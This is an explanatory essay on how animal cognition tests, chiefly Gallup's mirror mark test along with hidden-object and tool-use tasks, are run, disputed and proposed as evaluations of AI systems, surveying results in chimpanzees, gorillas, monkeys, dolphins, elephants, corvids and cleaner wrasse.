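# Mirror, hidden-object and tool-use tests from animal cognition as tests of machine self-awareness and reasoning

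## What these tests are and why they are proposed for machines

Comparative psychologists study animal minds, and developmental psychologists study how minds change as children grow. Both work with subjects who cannot describe what they know, so they have developed tests that rely on behavior instead of speech. Engineers and psychologists now give adapted versions of these tests to artificial systems, from robots to the programs behind chatbots. Most of the relevant tests involve a mirror, a hidden object or a tool.

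The standard mirror test is the mark test, which the American psychologist Gordon Gallup devised in 1970. An experimenter dyes a patch on an anaesthetised chimpanzee's brow, later brings in a mirror, and counts how often the chimpanzee touches the patch on its own skin.

In a typical hidden-object test, a child watches an experimenter put a toy under one of three identical cups and then swap that cup with one of the others. The experimenter records which cup the child lifts. The test is for object permanence, the ability to represent an object as still existing in a particular place while one cannot perceive it. Psychologists call the swap an invisible displacement because the toy is hidden while it moves, so the child has to infer where it went.

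In a tool-use test, a reward is out of reach. For example, a peanut lies in a clear tube too narrow for an ape's hand, and the ape can get it only by moving it with a nearby stick.

### How a behaviour supports a claim about a mind

Experimenters in these tests infer mental abilities from behaviour, such as touching a brow or lifting a cup. *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues, 2020) describes an example for computer scientists. In 2006, Seed and co-workers gave rooks, birds of the crow family, a transparent tube containing a piece of food, a stick and a trap. A rook could get the food by moving the stick the right way, but moving it the wrong way dropped the food into the trap, where the bird could not retrieve it.

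Some birds learned to choose correctly. That is the behaviour, and the capacity that might explain it is an understanding that food falls where it has nothing underneath it. But there is a cheaper explanation, associative learning: a bird tends to repeat whatever has brought a reward before, and so it may come to pull away from a certain visual feature with no grasp of why this works. On the original tube both explanations predict success, so success there cannot favour one over the other. The experimenters therefore built more tubes, with the same working parts in a different arrangement. A bird with nothing but a learned association should fail on these, and a bird that understood the trap should cope. Some rooks did cope, within a few trials, and the experimenters took this as evidence of causal understanding. (A sceptic can still press on the "few trials", which leave a little room for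 new learning.)

The strength of a nonverbal test depends almost entirely on its control conditions, in which the proposed capacity and a rival explanation predict different behaviour. As a simple control in his mark test, Gallup counted how often the chimpanzees touched the dyed skin before he brought in the mirror, so that touching caused by an itch would not be mistaken for self-recognition.

An experimental control can rule out only the alternative explanation it targets. The standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who tapped out answers to sums with his hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her December 2025 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Observers suspected the trainer of signalling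 to the horse, but Hans performed just as well when the trainer was absent, and an official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been using small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping. Removing the trainer was a good control for fraud, but it could not rule out involuntary cues from other questioners.

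Sometimes it takes years to find the right alternative explanation for a result. In 2007 a team reported that infants who had watched one puppet help a climber up a hill, and another push the climber down, reached for the helper. The team ran several controls, including one for a simple preference for upward motion. Five years later a different group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scenes but never in the others. When the group moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, the infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original first author objected in 2015 that the new scenes had obscured the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that such exchanges are common in psychology but rare in AI testing.

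### Errors in both directions

A false positive credits a subject with a capacity that it lacks, as with Clever Hans, and can occur even when scores are high. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from the 1960s in which chimpanzees saw a sample picture and then had to pick the matching one from several. They were right more than 90% of the time, but further conditions revealed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose in which display and were not matching pictures to the sample.

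A false negative is a test result that misses a capacity the subject has. Early studies found that dogs did badly at invisible displacement, and researchers concluded that dogs lacked object permanence. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) explain in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that the task was at fault, because the moving container distracted the dogs, which tracked it and lost the reward. Later work with several independent measures suggests that dogs do have object permanence. Psychologists describe such cases as a gap between competence, what a subject can do, and performance, what it shows under the demands of a particular task.

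Morgan's canon, a rule from the nineteenth-century British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, is that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher capacity where a lower one explains the behaviour. The rule guards against false positives, and Rane and colleagues recommend the same attitude to people who test language models. Many philosophers reject the canon, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, partly because there is no settled ranking of capacities from low to high, and partly because simplicity can favour either side. One general capacity may well be a simpler explanation than a new learned rule for every experiment. The canon can also lead to circular reasoning. If researchers credit associative learning whenever it fits the data, it will look widespread, which then becomes a reason to credit it again.

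One defence of Morgan's canon rests on evolution rather than simplicity. Higher faculties evolved out of lower ones, so they are rarer, and it takes more evidence to establish something rare. This argument is reasonable for crows but gives little support for applying the canon to machines, which did not evolve from other species. Researchers can still identify the least sophisticated process that could explain a machine's behaviour and run a condition that would reveal it. This stricter standard of proof reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

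Animal researchers use the term "functional teaching" when they have evidence of teaching-like behaviour but not of the mechanism behind it. Adult meerkats, for example, bring injured prey to young pups and do this less as the pups grow. Most definitions of teaching require the teacher to represent what the pupil knows, and nobody has shown that meerkats do. Rane and colleagues suggest the same label for language models.

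### Four things that "self-awareness" can mean

People often describe the mark test as a test of self-awareness, and the word covers at least four different things.

Self-recognition is treating an image, a scent or a text as belonging to or produced by oneself. Dogs do something like this by smell. They distinguish their own urine from that of other dogs, and they spend longer sniffing a sample of their own when an experimenter has added a foreign scent. A dog might tell its own scent from others without having a lasting idea of itself as an individual.

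A self-concept is a lasting representation of oneself as an individual that can be used in thought beyond the task at hand. A monkey that kept track of its own rank and used it to decide whom to threaten and where to feed would have at least a minimal self-concept. But it might still lack self-awareness in the strict sense, which is the ability to take oneself as an object of thought, for example by considering whether one has been too timid lately.

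Self-awareness differs from conscious experience and does not entail it. A subject has conscious experience if being that subject feels like something. A program could go through a record of its own mistakes, conclude that it is poor at long division and pass such problems to a calculator. It would be reasoning about itself, but nothing in this description requires it to feel anything. Experience does not seem to require self-awareness either, since a newborn can presumably be in pain without being able to think about itself.

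These cases are illustrations, not findings, and a critic could dispute any of them, for example by denying that a record of rank counts as a self-concept. They still show that the steps need separate arguments. Touching a dyed mark on the brow bears most directly on self-recognition, and any conclusion beyond that needs further argument.

### The case for testing machines as psychologists test animals

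The machines vary widely in how closely they resemble a laboratory animal. A robot has a physical body with motors and sensors, and it can stand in front of a real mirror. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it answers questions in writing. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and produces text, which an experimenter can use to choose the actions of a simulated or real body. A video model learns from film to predict or generate moving pictures. A trained agent in a simulated world controls a virtual body in three dimensions, and it has learned which actions bring reward by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning.

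In 2020, Shanahan and colleagues at DeepMind, Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge argued for using these tests on trained agents. Animal researchers take for granted that their subject has a body, is somewhere and wants something, which no one could assume of an AI system. A voice assistant cannot go into a maze, and most robots of the time would do nothing or something disastrous in a novel situation. By then, though, reinforcement learning could produce an agent that saw a simulated scene from its own position, moved through it and sought out green spheres that stood in for food. Any test with a food reward could in principle be adapted for such an agent. Crosby, Beyret and Halina had already proposed a collection of such tests in 2019, the Animal-AI Testbed, with 300 tasks in 12 categories.

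Shanahan and colleagues proposed such tests because language rests on older knowledge. To understand the sentence "The falling rock smashed the bottle", one has to know what an object is, what falling is and how one event causes another, and many animals seem to have some of this knowledge without having any words. The researchers held that an agent proves nothing by passing a test it has practised, and shows little by training with one style of container and passing with another. They wanted an agent to train on a quite different task involving hidden objects and then take the standard test with no further training.

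It was hard to get earlier machines to do anything in a novel situation, but a large language model gives a fluent answer to almost any question. Researchers mostly measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and Mitchell lists several ways a good score can mislead. The questions may have been in the training data (contamination). The model may piece an answer together from similar questions, or exploit an accidental regularity in the test. The benchmark may also lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is said to measure. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, gives the example of a sum about picking kiwis that also mentions that five of them were a bit smaller than average. The remark doesn't affect the answer, yet researchers from Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse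 on problems with such additions.

Mitchell's own group gave puzzles with coloured grids to people and to three reasoning models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, and asked for both the answer and the rule behind it. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Mitchell notes that the models' stated rules, right or wrong, almost always fitted the grids they produced. This is decent evidence that the rules reflect how the models reached their answers, though it doesn't show the mechanism directly. When the puzzles were presented as images, models sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid. An accuracy score alone would have hidden this competence, as well as the unintended rules behind some correct answers.

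Rane and colleagues describe an experiment in which pigeons had to match pictures. The pigeons memorised the answers when the set contained 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule when the same task used larger sets, of up to 768. A language model can memorise far more than a pigeon, so a benchmark that looks large to its designers may still reward recall.

Animal researchers cannot ask their subjects what they understand or whether they are aware of themselves. Language models can be asked, but their answers are less informative than they appear. Developers train many models not to claim consciousness or emotions, as described in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), so a denial partly reflects the training. This makes methods developed for subjects that cannot report appealing. Voudouris and colleagues add that these methods also help prevent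 researchers from underestimating machines. For example, language models have done badly at sums with long numbers partly because they process text in chunks, each of which may hold several digits. When researchers reduced that problem, performance rose greatly, which suggests that the form of the task had hidden some of the models' ability, as the moving container did in the dogs' test.

Some people think this approach is misguided because language models depend so heavily on text that methods for subjects without language have little to offer. Rane and colleagues reply that animal researchers already compare extremely different kinds of subject. That seems a fair defence of the method, but it does not justify using the tests unchanged. Textbooks describe the mark test and the three cups in detail, and those descriptions are very probably in the training data of any large model. A model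 can therefore pass a verbal version of a famous animal test by recall, as it can with a benchmark, unless the designers disguise or rebuild the test.

Comparative projects of this kind continue to appear. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares human and machine cognition on a large scale. *CheeseBench* (2026) gives language models published laboratory tests for rodents under a blind protocol. The model's only feedback is a numerical reward, which puts it in roughly the same position as a rat in a maze.

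## How the mirror test is run and who passes it

Every later mirror test, including those for robots and language models, is a variation on an experiment that Gallup published in 1970. Gallup (1977), in *Self-Recognition in Primates*, explained what had prompted it. Most animals treat their reflection as another animal, however long they look at it. People also have to learn to recognize themselves. Patients born blind who gained their sight through surgery at first reacted to a mirror as if someone else were there. But humans get years of practice with mirrors, and Gallup wondered whether other animals would also learn to recognize themselves if they had enough time.

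### The 1970 experiment

The subjects were four young wild-born chimpanzees, two male and two female, at the Delta Regional Primate Research Center in the United States. According to *Simian Selves*, Shmuely's (2026) history of the test and its later use in animal rights cases, the researchers first kept each chimpanzee alone in a small cage for two days. They then stood a full-length mirror in front of the cage for about 80 hours over ten days, occasionally moving it closer. The room was otherwise empty, so the chimpanzee had little else to look at.

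At first the chimpanzees bobbed, called and made threats at the mirror, as they would at a stranger. After two or three days this behaviour faded, and they started using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see, pick food from between their teeth, and watch themselves blow bubbles and make faces. They also spent less time looking at the mirror.

Researchers now usually divide this change into four stages. An animal first responds socially to its reflection, as if to a stranger. It then inspects the mirror as an object, for example by looking behind it. Next it repeats odd movements while watching the reflection, which can show it that the image moves whenever it does. Finally, it uses the mirror to examine its own body. Most species tested never get past the social responses.

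The tooth-picking and grooming convinced Gallup, but he expected other scientists to distrust his interpretation, so he devised the mark test as a check. After the tenth day he anaesthetised each chimpanzee, took the mirror away and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the upper half of the opposite ear with bright red dye. Once the chimpanzee had recovered, observers counted how often it touched the marked skin during 30 minutes without the mirror, then brought the mirror back and counted again.

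Gallup reported a more than 25-fold increase in touches. Summaries of the experiment often give one touch without the mirror and four to ten with it. Those numbers fit his figure if the one touch is the group's total and four to ten is the range for individual animals, since the four chimpanzees would then have made 22 to 34 touches in front of the mirror. They touched the marked brow more than twice as often as the marked ear. Some looked at or sniffed their fingers afterwards, although the dye had long dried, and the chimpanzees spent more time looking in the mirror than on the preceding days.

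### What each control excludes

Because the chimpanzee was anaesthetised, it could not feel anyone painting it and later touch the spot from memory. The dye had no smell and could not be felt on the skin, which Gallup had checked by trying it on himself several days before the test, so an itch or odour should not have revealed the mark. He also marked places that a chimpanzee cannot see without a mirror. The 30 minutes without a mirror tested all these precautions together.

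To test whether any chimpanzee would touch its face on seeing a red-marked animal in a mirror, Gallup anaesthetised and marked several similar chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They did not touch their marks and behaved as if they were looking at another chimpanzee, so the original four must have learned something during their ten days with a mirror. Gallup also put three species of macaque monkey through the same procedure, with up to 21 days of mirror exposure, and none of them used the mirror to examine itself or its marks.

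An animal might ignore a mark because it doesn't care about spots, so a failure also needs a control. In 1980 Gallup and his co-workers added a second mark where the animal can see it directly, such as on the wrist or belly. In *The Mirror Test*, Gallup, Anderson and Shillito report that animals which ignore a mark on the head do respond to a mark they can see directly. A lack of interest in marks is therefore a poor explanation for their failure.

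The order of the two counts in Gallup's procedure was harder to defend, because the period without the mirror always comes first, when the animal has only recently been under anaesthetic. Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*, argued that a drowsy chimpanzee touches its face less than usual. As the drug wears off, its ordinary face-touching returns, and some of those touches land on the marks by chance. The rise would then have nothing to do with the mirror. Monkeys touch their faces less than chimpanzees do, which could also explain why they failed. The chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror count against this theory, since they had also been anaesthetised but left their marks alone. Heyes did not accept them as an adequate control.

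Gallup and colleagues answered that most researchers wait until the animal has fully recovered from the drug, sometimes for more than 24 hours. They added that chimpanzees touch their marks as soon as the mirror appears and then lose interest, whereas touching should increase gradually if the animals were still recovering. Heyes had already objected that nobody had published figures on the timing, and that a burst of touching could just as well come from the excitement of getting the mirror back.

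She also described an experiment that would settle the matter. Researchers would count touches to the marked and unmarked brows and ears, with and without the mirror. They would film the animals with nobody else present, to prevent unintended cues like those Clever Hans had used. Excitement or recovery from the drug should increase touching of marked and unmarked areas alike, but a chimpanzee that had found the marks by looking in the mirror should touch the marked areas more than the unmarked ones, and only while the mirror was there.

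Two years later the primatologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues published a comparison of this kind. Their chimpanzees touched the marked brow and ear almost exclusively, and did so only when they could see themselves. This account comes from Gallup's side of the dispute, but the result is hard to reconcile with the anaesthetic theory.

### How many chimpanzees pass

Heyes also objected to Gallup's statistics, and this objection is harder to dismiss. Gallup had published only group totals, so readers could not tell whether every chimpanzee had touched its marks or one had done most of the touching. In Nautilus' *What do animals see in a mirror*, Gallup recalled that the result had been too obvious to require statistics.

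The effect looks much smaller in later studies that did give such details. In one experiment that Povinelli's group published in 1993, 30 chimpanzees touched their marks an average of 2.5 times without the mirror and 3.9 times with it. The standard deviation for the second figure, a measure of how widely the animals differed, was 8.0. Since no animal can make fewer than zero touches, a spread that large suggests that a few chimpanzees accounted for much of the total and many others made few touches or none. In a 1991 study by Swartz and Evans, only one of 11 chimpanzees touched its marks more often with the mirror than without it, and the average was 3.3 touches without the mirror and 2.9 with it. Two chimpanzees in a 1988 study showed the expected pattern, but each made just two touches.

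About 75% of young adult chimpanzees are commonly said to recognise themselves, and considerably fewer of the very young and the old. Heyes checked for this pattern in mark-test results from 38 chimpanzees, aged three to 31, that Povinelli's group had tested. She tried two definitions of a pass. The first required more touches with the mirror than without it. The second was stricter, and counted touches in the mirror condition only if the animal was facing the mirror and looking ahead. Passing was not reliably related to age under either definition, and under the first, younger animals did slightly better, if anything.

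These claims conflict less than they appear to. Heyes accepted that younger chimpanzees explore their own bodies less, and researchers often count such exploration in front of a mirror as evidence of self-recognition, alongside touches to a mark. The share of chimpanzees that "pass" at a given age therefore depends on which behaviors the researcher counts, and is hard to interpret without knowing them.

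Upbringing also seems to matter. Gallup and his co-workers gave the test to chimpanzees raised without contact with other chimpanzees, and these animals showed no sign of recognising themselves. Shmuely notes that this result fits oddly with the idea that an animal achieves self-recognition alone. Gallup concluded that a concept of self develops partly through interaction with others.

### The version for infants

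Beulah Amsterdam of the University of North Carolina published a version of the test for young children in 1972. PsyBlog's *The Mirror Test For Babies Reveals When The Self Emerges* (2024) credits her study with starting decades of research on self-recognition in infants. Bard, Todd and colleagues say in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants* that she and Gallup arrived at the method independently. Developmental psychologists later followed a different model from Gallup's. The best-known example is a 1979 study by Michael Lewis and Jeanne Brooks-Gunn.

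In the infant version, an adult puts a spot of rouge on the child's nose, usually while pretending to wipe it, and then lets the child look in a mirror. The child passes by touching the spot on its own face. Gallup and colleagues consider this less rigorous than the original test. The child is awake and may feel the rouge going on, and it can see part of its nose without the mirror. However, younger infants marked in the same place generally leave the rouge alone, so feeling it is unlikely to be enough to make a child reach for it.

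Towards the end of their first year, children mostly treat the reflection as company, smiling and babbling at it. Some are still doing so in their second year, when others become coy or avoid the mirror. A few start to touch the mark at around 18 months, and the majority do so by the age of two. (These ages come largely from Western children, and pass rates differ between cultures.)

A toddler may notice the spot and see no reason to do anything about it. One group of researchers therefore first gave children a doll with rouge under its eye and asked them to help clean it, which taught them that the spot should come off. More of them then passed the ordinary test, so some of the earlier failures probably came from a lack of motivation.

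Some people do not pass the mirror test. Gallup and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which autistic children developed self-recognition late, and as many as 30% did not show it. Some people with Alzheimer's disease lose the ability to recognise themselves in a mirror.

### Other apes, and monkeys

Orangutans have the best record after chimpanzees. Lethmate and Dücker reported success with them in 1973, though Heyes objected that those animals could have felt the marking or seen traces of pigment on their fingers. *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* (Suarez and Gallup, 1981) reported positive results with both species. The evidence for bonobos is weaker. Studies of two captive groups found that several animals used mirrors to explore their own bodies, but these studies lacked important controls. *Investigating self-recognition in bonobos* (2020) measured looking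 time instead, and found that after exposure to a mirror bonobos spent less time looking at themselves but no less time looking at unfamiliar bonobos.

Gorillas' results on the mirror test are puzzling. Suarez and Gallup used a control to confirm that their gorillas were interested in marks and motivated to touch them, but the gorillas still could not understand what the mirror showed about themselves. Sample sizes in this literature are small. Shmuely describes a 1981 test of two adult gorillas from the Houston zoo, which both spent time looking in the mirror but never touched their marks.

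This is surprising because gorillas are more closely related to humans and chimpanzees than orangutans are. If the capacity goes back to a common ancestor of all the great apes, gorillas should have inherited it. One explanation is that the test doesn't suit gorillas, because they treat a long stare as a threat and so may avoid studying their own faces. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by angling two mirrors so that an animal can't make eye contact with its reflection. According to Gallup and colleagues, animals that fail the ordinary test may then make fewer social displays, but they do not start to examine themselves.

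Povinelli proposed that gorillas had lost the trait during evolution and that an unusual upbringing could restore it. He had in mind Koko, a gorilla raised by humans and trained in a form of language, whose trainer reported that she had passed. But Koko was awake when she was marked, and her trainer compared her behaviour at the mirror with her behaviour before the marking, not with her behaviour when she was marked but had no mirror. As Heyes pointed out, something other than the mirror may therefore have drawn her attention to the spot.

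A later case does not fit Povinelli's idea well. Xebo, a gorilla who grew up among other gorillas at Barcelona Zoo, also appeared to recognise himself. The researchers who studied him attributed this to good living conditions and a stimulating environment. A team led by the biologist Jorg Massen also compared gorillas and chimpanzees at Burgers' Zoo in Arnhem. In Utrecht University's *Gorillas match chimpanzees in self-awareness study*, the team concludes that there is now solid evidence of self-awareness in gorillas, by which it seems to mean awareness of their own bodies. It encourages other researchers to use different types of test as well.

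Monkeys have been given much more time with mirrors. Gallup gave one crab-eating macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months and saw no convincing sign of self-recognition. Another team had no success with olive baboons, despite giving them up to 250 hours and trying to teach one to recognise itself, with raisins as the reward. Yet monkeys have trouble only with their own image in a mirror. With enough experience, a monkey that sees food or a person reflected will turn round to find the real thing.

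Marc Hauser and his co-workers appeared to have found an exception in 1995. They dyed the white head hair of cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, and the tamarins looked in the mirror for longer. Gallup and colleagues objected that any tamarin would stare at what it took to be another tamarin with bright purple hair. They also reviewed the videotapes and saw animals scratching as if at an itch, sometimes with a hind leg, without touching the dyed hair. Hauser's group later tried several times to reproduce its result and could not. *Wild recognition* (2025) describes a mark test on wild baboons, which rarely see a clear reflection. They too gave no good evidence of recognising themselves.

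### Dolphins, elephants and birds

Researchers dispute every claimed pass outside the apes. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022), a study of cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that may itself pass, gives a short list of undisputed cases that includes chimpanzees and, to a lesser degree, orangutans. Gallup's list was much the same half a century after his experiment.

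In his 1977 article he called porpoises, with their large and complex brains, an intriguing possibility, but he could not see how to design an objective test for an animal with flippers instead of hands. The researchers who later tested two male bottlenose dolphins had to rely on behaviour other than touching the mark. The marked dolphins approached the mirror sooner, circled their heads repeatedly and held the marked part of the body close to it. In *Through the looking glass* (2022), another team also found that marked dolphins used a mirror to inspect their marks. Inspection is a reasonable substitute for touching, though it leaves more to the observer's judgement.

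Elephants can touch their heads with their trunks, so they can take the standard mark test. In 2006 researchers put a large mirror in front of three female Asian elephants and gave each a visible mark on the head, plus an invisible sham mark to check whether the animal was reacting to the feel of the substance. One of the three touched the visible mark. The other two did not, though they behaved in other ways that could suggest self-recognition, and the researchers thought the mark might not have mattered enough to them. This is plausible, because elephants cover themselves in mud and dust, but almost any failure could be explained in a similar way. An earlier study of two Asian elephants had found no self-recognition, but critics said its mirror was too small.

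In 2008, Eurasian magpies became the first non-mammals to pass the mirror test, according to the researchers who tested them. The researchers put a small sticker on the throats of five birds, where a magpie cannot see it without a mirror. Some of the birds scratched at their throats when the sticker was red or yellow and they could see their reflection. They did not react when the sticker was black and therefore invisible against their black feathers. This control ruled out the feel of the sticker as the cause.

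In 2020 another group repeated the experiment closely, with more magpies, and could not reproduce the result. They said the earlier study's findings called for caution, but did not claim to have disproved them. That seems right, since the earlier study tested only five birds. If only some magpies have the ability, a group that small could include several of them or none.

A positive result in house crows has also failed to replicate. In 2019 researchers tested six wild-caught birds with a coloured or black mark on the throat, with and without a mirror. Four of the six reacted to the coloured mark when they first saw themselves. In *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* (2021), a second team tested five house crows and none passed. The team listed differences between the studies that might explain this, including the weight of the stickers and how long the birds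 had spent with the mirror and the mark. They also re-examined the four successes from 2019 and found that only two of those crows had reacted to the mark often. One of the others had preened heavily in front of the mirror even without a mark, so it could have touched its throat without recognising itself.

Laboratories run the mirror test differently, so it is hard to say whether magpies differ from crows or whether one laboratory used a more favourable procedure. Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues (2022), in *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species*, compared azure-winged magpies, ravens and carrion crows using the same procedure. The three species behaved differently towards the mirror, but none showed evidence of self-recognition in the mark test.

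## What passing the mirror test shows

Some psychologists thought that self-awareness in animals lay beyond objective study, since nobody can interview an animal. Gallup believed that the mark test had brought it within reach. To him, a chimpanzee that reached for its own brow on seeing a red mark in the mirror had shown that it was aware of itself. His inference needs three premises:

- The animal touches the mark because it takes the image in the mirror to be itself.
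- An animal can take an image to be itself only if it has a self-concept, a lasting representation of itself as an individual.
- An animal with a self-concept is self-aware.

Heyes raised two objections to this inference. She denied that anyone had shown apes using a mirror to inspect their own bodies, and said that even a clear demonstration would not imply a self-concept. Gallup and his co-authors answered the first objection at length and left the second to future research.

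### Does the animal take the image to be itself?

Povinelli's 1997 comparison of marked and unmarked skin is the best reply to Heyes's anaesthetic theory, but other results from his team also count against it. In one group of 20 chimpanzees, 12 touched the mark at least once before the mirror arrived, and only two touched it afterwards. If the animals had still been recovering from the anaesthetic, more of them should have touched the mark after the mirror arrived than before. Gallup (1998), in *Mirrors and radical behaviorism*, called Heyes's case "strong on dialogue and debate but weak on evidence", and he was probably right, at least about the anaesthetic.

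Povinelli helped defend the test against Heyes, but he also proposed that a chimpanzee could pass it without thinking that the image is itself. The chimpanzee may discover that the thing in the mirror does whatever it does, and conclude that this is an odd creature it can control by moving. When a red mark appears on the creature's brow, the chimpanzee can reach for its own brow to remove the mark or alert the creature to it.

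This explains the touching, but it doesn't explain as well why some of Gallup's chimpanzees then looked at their fingers or sniffed them. A chimpanzee would have little reason to do that if it thought the mark was on someone else's skin. Povinelli could answer that the chimpanzee has also learned that whatever is on the odd creature's body is on its own. But then it is hard to say how the creature differs from the chimpanzee's own reflection.

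The primatologist Frans de Waal thinks the mark test is hardly necessary for apes. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), he describes chimpanzees using his sunglasses as mirrors. They open their mouths wide and feel their teeth with a finger, or turn round to look at an injury on their backs. Heyes distrusted such observations because nobody can tell by watching an animal near a mirror whether the reflection is guiding its hand. Her caution is fair for a single scratch, but it is harder to sustain when an animal closely coordinates a whole range of behaviour with its reflection.

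### Matching what is seen to what is felt

Even if the chimpanzee takes the image to be itself, it may not need a self-concept to do so. The psychologist Robert Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist) proposed that it needs only kinaesthetic-visual matching, the ability to match what it feels its body doing with what it sees. On this account, the chimpanzee feels where its limbs are and how they are moving, and sees a figure in the mirror whose limbs move the same way at the same moment, so it treats the figure as a view of its own body. When it sees a mark on the figure's brow, it can then reach for its own brow.

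On this account, an animal has to represent only its body and what that body is doing now, not itself as an individual with a past or a place in a group. Engineers have since built robots that recognise themselves by matching movements, so the idea is at least workable.

Many subjects notice the match between their own movements and those in the image but still fail the mark test. Human infants can distinguish their own movements from other people's by about five months, roughly a year before any of them touch the mark. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* describes capuchin monkeys that distinguished live video of themselves from video with a one-second delay, yet gave no clear sign of self-recognition. To pass, an animal must also use the match to work out where on its own body an unfamiliar spot lies. Robert Mitchell's account needs to explain how it does that, but subjects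 that fail could well lack a good enough map of the body rather than a concept of themselves.

Heyes also used age differences to argue against the self-concept interpretation. In the data from Povinelli's group, chimpanzees explored their bodies in front of mirrors more and more between the ages of one and 15, and then much less as mature adults. If this behaviour measured a self-concept, chimpanzees would acquire one while growing up and lose it in adulthood. It is more likely that older chimpanzees find mirrors less interesting.

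### Trained pigeons and monkeys

In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner tried to show that an animal could pass the test without a self-concept. According to Nautilus, they trained three pigeons over ten days. They first rewarded the birds with food for pecking at blue dots they could see directly on their own bodies, then taught them to use a mirror to find blue dots on the wall behind them. For the test, each pigeon had a dot on its chest and a bib that hid the dot from direct view. The pigeons pecked at the dots on their own chests only when they could see them in the mirror.

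The pigeons had combined two habits they had learned separately, so it seems an animal can produce the right behaviour without the mental state Gallup inferred from it. This does not explain the behaviour of Gallup's chimpanzees, since nobody had rewarded them for touching marks. Epstein conceded that the conditioning that produces human-like behaviour in pigeons may not be what produces it in humans.

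The reliability of the result is also unclear. De Waal calls it impossible to replicate, citing a 1994 chapter. But Behaviorist Book Club summarises a later successful replication with two pigeons, so his verdict looks too strong.

In 2015 Chang and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys by making them face a mirror while a laser shone on their faces. De Waal says that the light was painful and that the monkeys received food rewards while they learned to connect the spot they saw with the spot they felt. After thousands of trials, they touched a dye mark on their own faces when they saw it in a mirror. They also touched marks on walls and on other monkeys, which suggests that they had partly learned a rule about touching marks. De Waal thinks that passing the test after such training shows little, and compares it to a monkey typing a line of Shakespeare that it has learned to type.

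His criticism applies less well to later experiments. In 2017 Chang and colleagues taught monkeys to link what they saw in the mirror precisely with where they felt their bodies to be, and reported that self-recognition then appeared spontaneously. *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* describes a gentler procedure with one female Japanese macaque. For two weeks an experimenter touched her and moved her limbs while she sat in front of a full-length mirror. A laser pointer then lit places on her body that she could see only in the mirror, and she repeatedly touched them. The experimenters never rewarded her for this or any other self-directed behaviour. By the end of the training she was also using the mirror to groom parts of herself she couldn't otherwise see.

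Whether a trained pass shows the same thing as a spontaneous one depends on what the training taught. If an experimenter rewards an animal for touching marks, a pass shows little beyond the training. The Japanese macaque had instead learned to match the body she saw with the body she felt, and her touching and grooming followed from that without reward. This looks much more like what the chimpanzees did, though the evidence comes from a single animal. Robert Mitchell's account predicts that learning this match is enough for an animal to pass, as it was here. Gallup would have to say either that two weeks of being touched gave the monkey a self-concept, or that she already had one and his test failed to detect it.

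Some monkeys behave this way without any training. Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010), in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, studied monkeys that had head implants for brain recordings. The monkeys soon stopped treating the reflection as another monkey and began to examine themselves. De Waal notes that they could probably feel the implant as well as see it. He calls this a felt mark test and considers it easier than the original, in which chimpanzees can detect the mark only by sight.

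### What counts as self-awareness

Gallup's third premise depends heavily on how self-awareness is defined. *Wild recognition*, the study of wild baboons, defines it as "the capacity to become the object of your own attention". A chimpanzee that examines its teeth in a mirror meets that definition almost automatically, but attending to its teeth is not the same as thinking about itself. Psychologists sometimes distinguish public self-awareness, which concerns the visible body, from private self-awareness, which concerns one's own mental states. The mark test provides direct evidence only about public self-awareness.

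In people, self-recognition and the ability to attribute mental states to others can each occur without the other, although Gallup expected them to go together. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* points out that children recognise themselves in mirrors long before they pass the Sally–Anne test, in which a child must predict what someone with a false belief will do. Conversely, certain kinds of brain damage stop adults from recognising their reflection but leave them able to reason about what other people think.

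### The cleaner wrasse

Cleaner wrasse, which eat parasites off larger fish, have challenged Gallup's inference more than any of the monkeys. In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019), Kohda, Hotta and colleagues gave ten wild-caught wrasse a mirror, and seven attacked it. The fighting stopped within a week. Meanwhile, the fish began to move strangely near the glass, for example by swimming upside down or dashing along it, about 36 times an hour on the third and fourth days. Each fish had one or two favourite movements, and none did this towards a real fish behind glass. The researchers thought the wrasse might be testing whether the image moved when they did.

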